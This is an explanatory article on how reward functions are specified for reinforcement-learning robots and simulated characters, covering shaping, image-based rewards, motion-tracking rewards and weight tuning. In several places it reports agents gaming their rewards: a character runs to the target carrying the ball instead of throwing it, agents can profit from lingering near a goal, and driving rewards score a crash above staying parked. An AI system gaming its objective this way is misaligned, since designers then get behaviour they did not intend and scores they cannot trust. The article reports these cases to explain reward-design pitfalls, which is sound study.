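# Hand-written goals and learned rewards: specifying what a learning agent should do

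## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent can be a robot, a simulated character or a program that plays a game. The reward is a number that follows each action, and in the simplest form of the method it is the agent's only information about what its designers wanted. Someone therefore has to decide what earns reward, and how much. *RARM* (2026), which presents one way around this problem, describes reward design as a lasting constraint on reinforcement learning for robots that handle objects.

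Engineers can often program a factory robot's movements directly, without any learning, because they design the robot and its surroundings together (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). In a kitchen, cups differ and people move things like the kettle, so nobody can write down every combination in advance. One example is a robot arm that has to learn to put a cup on a kitchen shelf.

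### States, actions and returns

At any moment, the *state* is the set of facts that matter for the job: the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cup, and whether the gripper is holding it. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as turning each joint slightly. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands, and training adjusts that network. The *reward function* gives a number to each state or step.

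Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, combine these pieces in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. This adds a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, since the same grip may hold one time and slip the next. It also assumes that the present state is enough to predict what comes next. Kroemer and colleagues acknowledge that this fits most real robots only loosely, because the robots observe only part of the state (for example, a camera across the room can't show whether a cup is full).

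The agent learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Since the same policy can do well on one attempt and badly on the next, the quantity to maximise is an average, the expected discounted return:

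$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen while the robot follows $\pi$.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. A step that ends with the cup on the shelf earns 1, and every other step earns −0.1, as a charge for time and energy. The arm grips the cup, lifts it, and sets it down on the shelf. The rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 1, so the return is

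$$-0.1 + 0.9\times(-0.1) + 0.81\times 1 = 0.62.$$

Suppose this careful policy works eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the cup safely on the table after three steps, for a return of −0.271. Its expected return is then about 0.44. A hasty policy grabs the cup and flings it at the shelf, which takes only two steps. When flinging works, the return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. When it fails, the cup breaks on the floor and the return is −0.19. If it works seven times in ten, the hasty policy's expected return is about 0.50, which is higher than the careful policy's.

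The designer left broken cups out of this reward function, so breaking one carries no extra penalty. If the designer changes the reward for a step that breaks the cup from −0.1 to −1, the hasty policy's expected return drops to 0.26 and the careful policy is again the better one. Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter (multiplying all of them by ten would not change which policy is better), so adding or changing one term also changes the relative weight of all the others.

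Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a rough guess at the reward is often good enough, but that some tasks take a great deal of trial and error or a delicate balance between conflicting aims. Robot tasks tend to have several aims at once. Kroemer and colleagues give the example of picking up a mug while using as little energy as possible and not colliding with anything. They write the reward for task $i$ as $R_i = G_i - C$, where $G_i$ is the part specific to the task and $C$ is a background cost that goes with the robot. When the robot moves on from cups to plates, the cost for energy and collisions can stay the same, but somebody has to rewrite the goal part.

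### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest goal part is 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse* reward. A *dense* reward gives feedback throughout the attempt, usually as an estimate of progress. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), which divides robot rewards in the same way, notes that sparse rewards are widely used on real robots. They are attractive because the designer only has to define success and can leave the agent to learn how to achieve it.

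An untrained robot hardly ever earns a reward of 1. Suppose five things have to go right in a row: the arm reaches the cup, the gripper closes around it, the cup comes up, it clears the edge of the shelf, and it lands upright. If random movement gets each of these right one time in ten, full success comes about once in 100,000 attempts. At thirty seconds an attempt, the first 1 takes an average of five weeks. Until then, every attempt scores 0, so the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

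Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a reward given only for final success doesn't distinguish actions that advance the task from those that make no difference or undo earlier progress. An attempt that brings the cup within a centimetre of the shelf and then drops it gets the same 0 as one in which the arm never moves. Longer tasks make learning harder, because successes are rarer and the robot makes more decisions before it gets any feedback. Even a success after two hundred actions is hard to learn from, because the single 1 doesn't show which actions mattered. Discounting also shrinks the reward, so with $\gamma$ at 0.99, a 1 received two hundred steps later counts for only 0.13 at the start.

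Engineers therefore add guidance. For the cup, an obvious choice is a reward that grows as the cup gets closer to the shelf, which helps immediately because every centimetre now affects the reward. But if the cup starts directly underneath the shelf, the straight line to the goal runs through the board, and an arm that keeps shortening the distance ends up pressing the cup against the underside. To bring the cup out and around the edge, the arm would first have to increase the distance and lose reward. The designer can fix this case by adding a waypoint in front of the shelf, but that waypoint is only right for this shelf. *RARM* attributes the need for such task-specific additions, known as reward shaping, to the combination of sparse rewards and long tasks.

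There is a way to add guidance that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from a few demonstrations, uses it, and calls it by its usual abbreviation, PBRS (potential-based reward shaping). The designer picks a *potential* $\phi$, a score for how promising each state is, and adds the change in that score to the original reward $R_t$:

$$R'_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

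where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R'_t$ is the shaped reward. Let $\phi$ be 0 with the cup on the table, 0.3 once the gripper holds it, 0.6 once it is in the air, and 0 again when the attempt is over. Take the sparse reward this time, so that the three steps earn 0, 0 and 1, and keep $\gamma$ at 0.9. The shaped rewards come out as 0.27, 0.24 and 0.4. Discounted and added up, they make 0.27 + 0.216 + 0.324 = 0.81, exactly the return of the sparse reward alone. The additions cancel over the attempt as a whole, so lifting and lowering the cup over and over gains nothing, yet the robot has some feedback from its very first step.

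Someone still has to supply $\phi$. A potential based on straight-line distance would still steer the robot's early attempts up against the underside of the shelf. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the robot may take a long time to find it.

### From a description of the goal to a reward

People would normally explain a household job by saying "put the cup on the shelf", showing a photograph of the cup in its place, or doing the job once themselves, rather than by giving a set of numbers. Each of these three methods is a *goal representation*, the form in which a person describes success to the agent.

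Zhang and colleagues compare the main forms, each of which has drawbacks. Language is easy to supply but tends to leave out physical detail, such as which way up the cup should be or how close to the edge it can stand. A goal image or a demonstration includes that detail, but a person has to produce it, and it can be hard to compare with the current scene if the viewpoint, the object's appearance or the arrangement has changed. A condition in code, such as "the cup's height equals the shelf's height", is precise as long as the program has access to the cup's height, which is available in a simulator but usually not in a real kitchen.

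An image isn't yet a reward, however. It becomes one only once someone chooses how to measure closeness to it. Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, made this step explicit. They had in mind tasks for which a programmer would struggle even to name the right variables, such as folding origami, where it is far from clear which numbers would describe a correct figure. Their reward compares an image of the agent's present situation, $T_A$, with an image of the goal, $T_G$:

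$$F(T_A,T_G)=\frac{1}{e^{D(T_A,T_G)}}$$

$D$ is the distance between the two images. The reward is 1 for a perfect match, where the distance is 0, and falls to about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.05 at a distance of 3. The formula stays the same from task to task, so a new task needs only a new picture. Edwards and colleagues present this as the formula's main advantage.

The choice of $D$ still matters a good deal. If $D$ subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, switching on a lamp can increase the measured distance to the goal even though the cup hasn't moved. Edwards and colleagues instead compared summaries of the edges and shapes in the two images, leaving out colour and texture. The goal image can then come from a source other than the robot's own camera. However, this comparison can't distinguish a red cup from a blue cup of the same shape, which is a problem if the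 task is to put away the red one.

A designer who uses a clip of someone doing the task must also decide whether to compare it with the robot's motion frame by frame or as a whole. An arm that reproduces the recorded movement perfectly but two seconds late would score badly if compared frame by frame, but well if compared as a whole.

### Writing, copying and inferring

Writing the reward, the approach described so far, is one way to tell an agent what to do. In their survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical hand-written reward as having two parts: one for how close the robot is to its target, and one that checks whether the particular task is done (for example, whether the gripper has let go of a bowl and left it on a plate). They observe that the work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

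A second method, *behavioural cloning*, uses no reward. A person repeatedly steers the arm through the job while the computer records the camera images and motor commands. Each recording is called a *demonstration*. A network then learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce the command the person gave in each situation. According to *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, the benefits are that nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring. Developers increasingly use this method to train robot foundation models, which are large networks meant to serve many tasks and sometimes many robot bodies. However, small errors accumulate in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, as *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* notes, and the network also copies the flaws in clumsy demonstrations.

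Another approach is to infer a reward function that would account for examples of the task, and then train a policy on that reward. When the examples are demonstrations, this is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They sought the reward instead of copying the behaviour directly because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans*. If someone raises the shelf by ten centimetres, the recorded motor commands are wrong, but "the cup stands upright on the shelf" still describes the task. Another reason to infer the reward is that it can be hard to write down exactly how to trade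 one aim against another. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, which people can demonstrate easily even when they can't specify those trade-offs.

Researchers have also learned rewards from data other than demonstrations. Liang and colleagues list people's preferences between attempts, examples of success and unlabelled video. A *learned reward model* is any reward function fitted to data in this way, usually a neural network.

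In practice, people mix these methods. *LeRobot* cites HIL-SERL, a 2024 training system that combines previously recorded data, a learned reward classifier and human interventions during training. It can reach near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks within one to two hours of training on a real robot. The system doesn't need a detailed hand-written reward, but people still have to provide examples for the classifier and stand beside the robot to step in when it goes wrong.

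Learning the reward can remove human effort, but it can also just move that effort to data, features and checks. The work of choosing features is easy to overlook. Abbeel and Ng treat the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features, so their algorithm finds the weights, but a person has to choose the features first. Checking can also take a lot of work. To test whether current general-purpose reward models respond to the state of a task, Liang and colleagues had to label 1,117 videos of real robots, marking which conditions held at each moment and whether the camera's view was good enough to judge.

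## Writing a goal by hand: target images, motion templates and tracking rewards

Edwards and colleagues use an image-matching reward, $F=e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the distance between the goal image and an image of the agent's current situation. Before computing $D$, someone has to choose what the images show and which details count.

### What the goal picture shows

The simplest choice is a picture of how the whole scene should look at the end. For the cup on the shelf, this would be a photograph of the kitchen with the cup in place. The photograph also fixes the kettle's position, so the agent loses reward if somebody has moved the kettle.

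A picture cropped to the cup and the bit of shelf around it avoids this. The program slides the crop across the current camera image, finds the spot that resembles it most, and compares the crop with that spot.

A single frame can't describe a movement such as a wave or a smile. For these, Edwards and colleagues borrowed the *motion template* from computer vision, which is one image that summarises where and how recently movement occurred in a video. The program first subtracts each frame from the next and marks every pixel whose brightness changed by more than a threshold. Call that mark $\sigma_t$, which is 1 where something moved at time $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The program then updates the template $\mu$ one pixel at a time:

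$$\mu_t=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if the pixel is marked } (\sigma_t=1)\\ \mu_{t-1} & \text{if it is unmarked and } \mu_{t-1}\ge\tau-\delta\\ 0 & \text{if it is unmarked and } \mu_{t-1}<\tau-\delta\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the current time, which increases with every frame, and $\delta$ sets how long a trace of movement lasts. Suppose $\tau$ counts frames, $\delta$ is 2, and a hand sweeps past a pixel on the left at frame 1, one in the middle at frame 2 and one on the right at frame 3. At frame 4 the cutoff $\tau-\delta$ is 2, so the left pixel drops from 1 to 0, while the middle and right pixels stay at 2 and 3. The template therefore gets brighter towards the right. A sweep in the other direction would make it brighter towards the left.

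The goal video doesn't have to show the agent. A person could film herself doing the task, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that even a video of an animal or a cartoon character might work for some agents.

The program then prepares the two pictures for comparison. It crops each one to the smallest rectangle around its non-black pixels and rescales one to the size of the other, so that a small smile in a corner of the frame can match a large one in the centre. Next it computes a *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG), a standard description of edges and shapes. At each pixel it measures how the brightness changes towards the neighbouring pixels, which gives the direction of any edge there. It divides the picture into cells, counts the edge directions within each cell, and joins all the counts into one long list, $H(T)$. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two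 lists:

$$D(T_A,T_G)=\lVert H(T_A)-H(T_G)\rVert$$

With large cells, small shifts in position matter less, because an edge that moves slightly usually stays in the same cell. Smaller cells capture finer detail but take longer to compute.

### Two games and a robot's face

Edwards and colleagues tried the reward on two video games and a simulated robot face. In each case they also trained an agent on a conventional reward, which they wrote using the program's internal variables. The picture-based reward had no access to those variables, but it needed a good many choices of its own:

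| Task | Goal picture | HOG cell size (*h* = height of the cropped picture) | Template timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Black screen, drawn in a paint program | .03*h* | None |
| Flappy Bird | Crop of a screenshot, with the bird dragged between the pipes | .1*h* | None |
| Robot face, robot footage | Motion template from the simulator | .05*h* | τ starts at .1 and rises by .4 a frame; δ = \|t+1\|/3 |
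| Robot face, human footage | Motion template from videos of people | .05*h* | τ starts at .1 and rises by .3 a frame; δ = \|t+1\|/4 |

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. The goal picture was black because a screen with no bricks left is nearly black. Over 60,000 games, the agent with this reward reached a score close to the best possible, so one drawing was enough to teach it the game. The agent with the conventional reward, 1 point per brick, started well and then got worse. Edwards and colleagues attributed this to a learning rate that probably needed tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that the picture was the better reward.

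In Flappy Bird, the player flaps a bird's wings to steer it through gaps between pipes. The conventional reward was 1 for each moment between the pipes, 0.1 for every step and −1 for a crash. Again the picture-based agent scored higher. But any reward that is positive at every step encourages the agent to keep the bird alive, even if the pictures are a poor guide. Edwards and colleagues recognised this, so they played both games themselves and looked at which screens earned the most and the least reward. They found that the reward did favour the relevant screens.

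The third task used a simulated face of the humanoid robot Kobian. The agent had 10 steps to make the face look happy or surprised, using 13 actions that moved points on the eyebrows and mouth. It learned both expressions with a motion template from the robot's simulator, as did an agent with a conventional reward based on the distance to a target face. With templates from videos of people, learning converged for the surprised face but not for the happy one, although the happy policy seemed to be approaching a particular set of actions. The happy face still had the right general features, with the mouth stretched sideways and slightly open. Edwards and colleagues had to judge this by eye, because a high reward doesn't guarantee that the expression is right.

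They acknowledge that they chose the reward's features by hand instead of learning them, and that each form of goal picture needs "quite a few parameters". In their view, these are like any other settings that a learning system may need. This is only partly convincing, because a learning rate affects how quickly the agent learns, whereas the cell size and the template's timing change what it earns reward for. Switching from robot footage to human footage was supposed to need only a new goal video, but they also changed both timing settings.

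### A reward that is never zero

The reward $e^{-D}$ is greater than zero for every picture, however bad the match. Suppose that the attempt ends once the task is complete, and that the agent has reached a partial match with $D=2$. Each step it spends there earns $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding that position forever is worth

$$\frac{0.135}{1-0.99}=13.5,$$

while completing the task once and stopping is worth 1. The best policy is therefore to get fairly close and stay there. A limit on the number of steps helps only if it is very short, because waiting overtakes finishing on the eighth step.

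Edwards and colleagues describe their reward functions as "an infinite source of rewards, even if the agent is performing incorrectly". They limited the length of each attempt and left a proper solution to future work. The problem didn't affect the robot face because finishing an expression didn't end the attempt, so the agent could hold the expression and keep earning a high reward at every remaining step.

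One possible fix is to subtract 1 from every reward. A partial match then gives −0.865 per step and a perfect match gives 0, so the agent has a reason to finish. In Flappy Bird, however, almost every step would then have a negative reward, and the agent could avoid further penalties by crashing as soon as possible. Potential-based shaping, with the match as the potential, avoids both problems because it rewards changes in the match rather than its level. But the designer then needs a separate reward for success, which the target image was meant to replace.

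### Why pixels are a poor measure of closeness

Comparing images pixel by pixel, which HOG features were one way to avoid, is sensitive to lighting and also gives large objects more weight than small ones. Suppose that in a 64-by-64-pixel camera image, the robot's arm covers 600 pixels and the cup covers 20. If the cup is in the wrong place, about 40 pixels differ from the goal image, 20 where the cup is and 20 where it should be. If the arm is in the wrong place, up to 1,200 pixels differ. The agent can therefore reduce the error far more by matching the arm's position in the goal image than by moving the cup. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) describe this as a common failure on their robot. The arm and its shadows dominated the error, and the robot matched the arm's position while disregarding smaller objects.

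Pixel error also gives little guidance when the cup is far from its goal position. Once the cup no longer overlaps its place in the goal image, those 40 pixels differ whether it is 10 centimetres away or 50. Moving it closer doesn't raise the reward until the two outlines begin to overlap, so the reward looks dense but is in effect sparse. Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, call a reward for matching raw pixels "both uninformative and overconstrained", since most tasks don't require every pixel to match.

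One early remedy was to measure distance in a learned summary of the image. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. The list is the image's position in a *latent space*, and training tends to place similar scenes near each other there. The robot first collected images by moving at random, and the networks trained on those, without anyone labelling them. The reward was then

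$$r(s,g)=-\lVert e(s)-e(g)\rVert,$$

where $e(s)$ is the encoder's summary of the current image and $e(g)$ its summary of the goal image. This reward is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise, so an agent can't profit from lingering near the goal.

In a simulated pushing task, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward and found that the robot learned faster with latent distance than with pixel error. They then had a real robot arm push a puck to the position shown in a goal image. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended up 4.5 centimetres from the goal on average, compared with 14.9 centimetres for an earlier method that used pixel error. The simulated comparison is better evidence about the reward, because the earlier method also fed raw images to its policy and the reward therefore accounts for only part of the gap on the real robot.

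Nair and colleagues also found that exact measurements do not always help. In a simulation with two pucks, the image-based method outperformed an agent that had the pucks' true coordinates for both its observations and its reward. The researchers suspect that the coordinate-based reward had local optima, positions from which every small change lowers the score even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

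Measuring distance in a latent space has problems too. Srinivas and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to reconstruct images may keep details that don't matter for the task and leave out important things that take up little of the image. It would probably miss a small cup, for example. They instead trained the encoder as part of a planner that had to reproduce demonstrated actions, so that distances would reflect what matters for acting. They then passed the negative distance through an exponential to get a reward between 0 and 1, much as Edwards and colleagues had done. This method needs demonstrations before it can produce any reward.

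Ebert and colleagues had the user point instead. The user clicks on a pixel of the object, such as the cup's handle, and then on the place where it should go. A video-prediction model, which has learned from the robot's own random movements, estimates where that *designated pixel* would end up after a given series of actions. Because the model is uncertain, its estimate is a set of probabilities over positions. The cost of a series of actions is the expected distance to the goal point, added up over the steps ahead:

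$$c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t\sim P_t}\left[\lVert \hat d_t-d_g\rVert\right]$$

Here $\hat d_t$ is a possible position of the pixel at step $t$, $P_t$ gives the probabilities of those positions, and $d_g$ is the goal point. If the model gives an 80% chance that the pixel will be 3 pixels from the goal and a 20% chance that it will be 10 pixels away, the cost for that step is 4.4. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Ebert and colleagues used this cost for planning instead of training a policy. The robot compares many sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost, and plans again.

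This measure isn't affected by the arm, the shadows or anything else the user didn't click on. It also decreases steadily as the cup approaches its goal, even from far away. On 16 tasks that involved pushing, grasping and folding cloth, the robot brought the chosen pixel to within 15 pixels of the goal in 75% of trials. A program that gripped the object at the first point and carried it to the second did so in 18.75%. Since that program had no predictive model, the comparison tests the whole system more than it tests this measure.

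The system also has to track the chosen point as it moves. In a separate pushing experiment, three tracking methods each succeeded 83% of the time for pushes of 15 centimetres. For pushes of 30 centimetres, success ranged from 20% when the robot relied on the model's own predictions to 66% with a network that Ebert and colleagues had trained to match the current image to the start and goal images.

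Clicking on pixels suits a task like "move this object there". With one camera, the user can't specify a height, so Ebert and colleagues added a second camera for tasks in three dimensions. The object has to stay in view, which rules out putting it in a box and closing the lid. A fixed goal point also can't express "in front of the plate, wherever the plate is". For such tasks they trained a success classifier, a network that predicts from an image whether the task is complete. In their tests of relative arrangements, distance in pixels and distance in a latent space both did poorly.

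### Following a recorded motion

For acrobatics or a natural walk, the goal is the movement itself. Simulated characters rewarded only for moving forward tend to develop flailing limbs and lopsided gaits. Designers have added penalties for effort and hard impacts, but Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) report in *DeepMimic* that these penalties take considerable insight to write and often improve the motion only modestly. They instead rewarded the character for imitating a recorded movement.

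The recordings were mostly motion capture, which measures an actor's movements. Where that was impractical, as for a dinosaur and a dragon, an artist animated the motion by hand. A recording contains poses but not the forces that produced them, so the character has to find its own actions by trial and error. Thirty times a second, the *tracking reward* compares the character's body with the matching frame of the recording.

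The total reward has an imitation part and, where there is a further task such as hitting a target, a task part:

$$r_t=0.7\,r^I_t+0.3\,r^G_t$$

The imitation part is itself a weighted sum of four terms:

$$r^I_t=0.65\,r^p_t+0.1\,r^v_t+0.15\,r^e_t+0.1\,r^c_t$$

The terms compare the angles of the joints ($r^p$), the speeds at which the joints turn ($r^v$), the positions of the hands and feet ($r^e$), and the position of the centre of mass ($r^c$):

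$$r^p_t=\exp\Big[-2\sum_j\lVert\hat q^j_t\ominus q^j_t\rVert^2\Big]\qquad r^v_t=\exp\Big[-0.1\sum_j\lVert\hat{\dot q}^j_t-\dot q^j_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$r^e_t=\exp\Big[-40\sum_e\lVert\hat p^e_t-p^e_t\rVert^2\Big]\qquad r^c_t=\exp\Big[-10\,\lVert\hat p^c_t-p^c_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

A hat marks a value from the recording. The letter $j$ runs over the joints and $e$ over the two hands and two feet. The symbol $\ominus$ stands for the rotation, in radians, that would align the character's joint with the recorded one. Like the image reward of Edwards and colleagues, each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

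| Term | Weight | Scale | An error and the score it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.65 | 2 | One joint off by 0.5 radians (29°): 0.61 |
| Joint speeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | One joint off by 3 radians a second: 0.41 |
| Hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | One hand off by 10 cm: 0.67 |
| Centre of mass | 0.1 | 10 | Off by 10 cm: 0.90 |

A frame with all four of these errors gets an imitation reward of 0.63. The *scale*, the number inside each exponential, sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. With a scale of 40, a hand 10 centimetres out of place still scores 0.67, but one 30 centimetres out scores only 0.03. Beyond that the score is practically zero, so this term does little to help the character bring its hand closer.

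*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a character generally can't match a recording perfectly. When an animator transfers a person's movements to a character with different proportions, the feet may slide or sink into the ground, and some poses are out of balance. The character has to be less accurate somewhere, and the weights determine where. If it could match the recording perfectly, every term would be 1 and the weights wouldn't matter.

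In an example with only two of the terms, behaviour X scores 0.9 on joint angles and 0.5 on hands and feet, while behaviour Y scores 0.7 on joint angles and 0.8 on hands and feet.

| Weights (joint angles / hands and feet) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | **0.82** | 0.72 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.66 | **0.76** |

With the first pair of weights, training favours X, which has the better posture. With the second, it favours Y, whose hands and feet are closer to the right places. The two behaviours tie when joint angles have a weight of 0.6. *DeepMimic* uses a weight of 0.65 for joint angles and 0.15 for hand and foot positions, which is close to the first pair. Those weights might be fine for a dance, but for putting a cup on a shelf the designer would probably want Y, because the hand has to reach the shelf.

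Changing the scales can also reverse the result. If the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, where Y wins, but the scale for hands and feet drops from 40 to 10, X and Y score 0.84 and 0.95 on that term instead of 0.5 and 0.8. The totals become 0.86 for X and 0.85 for Y, so X is ahead again.

These numbers vary between versions of the method. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) used a version that adds a fifth term, for the velocity of the pelvis, and gives each joint its own weight. Its scale for hands and feet was 1, so a hand 30 centimetres out of place scores 0.91, compared with 0.03 under the 2018 formula.

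The balance between imitation and task matters as well. Peng and colleagues trained characters with both parts of the reward, with imitation alone and with the task alone, and counted how often they hit a target:

| Task | Both parts | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hit the target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Imitation alone rarely worked, since a perfect copy of a baseball pitch sends the ball wherever the original pitcher aimed. The task reward alone gave the best score for throwing, but the character achieved it by running to the target with the ball, because the reward depended on how close the ball got to the target. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. When the imitation reward was added, the character threw the ball but missed more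 often.

Peng and colleagues used the same imitation weights for every skill, from walking to cartwheels, and for four different bodies. Still, they list the reward's hand-made measure of similarity among the method's limitations, and say that balancing imitation against the task needs some care. Another limitation is that the recording advances at a fixed speed, so a character that stumbles can't take extra time to recover without falling behind the frame it has to match.

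*DeepMimic* is still "often a good starting point", according to Peng (2025) in *MimicKit*, a collection of software for motion imitation. *PDM* (2026) notes that researchers now use this kind of frame-by-frame matching to control the whole bodies of real humanoid robots. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) and *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) keep the comparison with a recording but replace the hand-set weights with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the character's errors from a perfect match.

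### Where an attempt starts and when it ends

The tracking reward wasn't enough by itself to teach a backflip. A character that starts every attempt standing on the ground has to jump well before it can discover the high reward for turning over in the air. Until it can also land, it earns less by jumping than by staying on its feet. Peng and colleagues therefore started each attempt at a random moment of the recording, a technique they call *reference state initialisation*. Some attempts begin with the character upside down in mid-air, so it experiences the rewarding part of the flip long before it can reach that position by itself. Starting halfway through a backflip is easy in a simulator but not possible with a real robot.

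They also used *early termination*. When the character's head or torso touches the ground, the attempt ends and the character earns no reward for the remaining time. Because the tracking reward is always positive, ending an attempt early works as a penalty. It also keeps the algorithm from training mostly on a character struggling on the floor. Without this rule, the character fell over and then mimed the backflip on the ground, according to Robohub's account of the project for general readers, *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018).

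Peng and colleagues measured the effect of removing each aid, mostly with one training run per setting. The scores are average returns, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible:

| Skill | Both aids | Without random starts | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

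Walking hardly needed either aid, but early termination made a large difference to the other three skills. Judging by the scores, random starts seem to matter much less, but the backflip score understates their effect. The character trained without them scored 0.730, which is 92% of what the character that did the flip earned, but it only made a small hop backwards and stayed upright. The hop probably matched the recording well enough before take-off and after landing to make up for the frames in between. Peng and colleagues discovered the failure by watching the motion, because the return alone barely revealed it.

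A stricter stopping rule, which has since become standard, ends the attempt when the character's pose strays too far from the recording, even if the character hasn't fallen. When Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues switched this rule off to compare several methods on equal terms, half of the *DeepMimic* training runs for the backflip and the cartwheel settled on poor solutions. Peng reports that switching it on generally makes tracking much more accurate and more consistent from run to run. The designer also has to choose how far the pose can stray before the attempt ends.

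## What tuning a written reward costs, and whether language models can do it

An engineer who has chosen reward weights, such as *DeepMimic*'s 0.65 for joint angles, still has to train an agent to see how it behaves. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) describe reward design as a four-step loop. The engineer decides how the agent should behave, writes a reward function whose best policy would behave that way, trains an agent with it, and checks the result. If the agent does something else, the engineer changes the reward and trains again.

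Testing each change to the reward takes a full training run, and a bad result doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so an agent can fail even when the reward is right. If a robot arm keeps dropping cups, the penalty for a drop may be too low, or the arm may need more training. Most research avoids this problem by using benchmarks that come with a reward. But in a real application, the reward can decide whether the project succeeds, as Roy notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

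### Searching for the weights

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the work grows as a task gets more requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while meeting up to three extra conditions: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward $R$ paid for progress and for reaching the goal, and each broken condition subtracted a penalty:

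$$R'=R-w_1\mathbf{1}_{\text{not looking}}-w_2\mathbf{1}_{\text{in lava}}-w_3\mathbf{1}_{\text{no energy}}$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 on steps where the agent breaks its condition and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

| Conditions | Training runs | Runs that met the conditions and did well on the main task |
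|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so most weights worked. Avoiding lava interferes much more, because the agent ignores the lava if the penalty is low and gets distracted from the goal if it is high. A fourth condition would increase the search from 343 runs to 2,401. An experienced engineer wouldn't try every combination, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise or a better search method would help. But all 343 combinations failed, so an engineer who started from any of them would still have had to adjust the weights.

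They propose letting the engineer state the limits directly, for example "in the lava on at most 1% of steps", and having the algorithm adjust the penalties during training. In its basic form, the update for the penalty weight $\lambda_k$ is

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_k-d_k)\big),$$

where $J_k$ is the share of steps on which the agent breaks condition $k$, $d_k$ is the share allowed, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If the agent spends 5% of its steps in the lava, the penalty keeps rising until that share falls to 1%. The engineer no longer has to find the weights, but still has to think of every condition.

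### Rewards that prefer a crash

Self-driving cars have many such conditions, and mistakes in them matter more. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. The eight teams that explained how they arrived at their reward had all written a weighted sum, then changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an attempt and the length of a time step.

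Knox and colleagues then checked whether each reward scores a car higher for driving halfway to its destination and crashing or for staying parked. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

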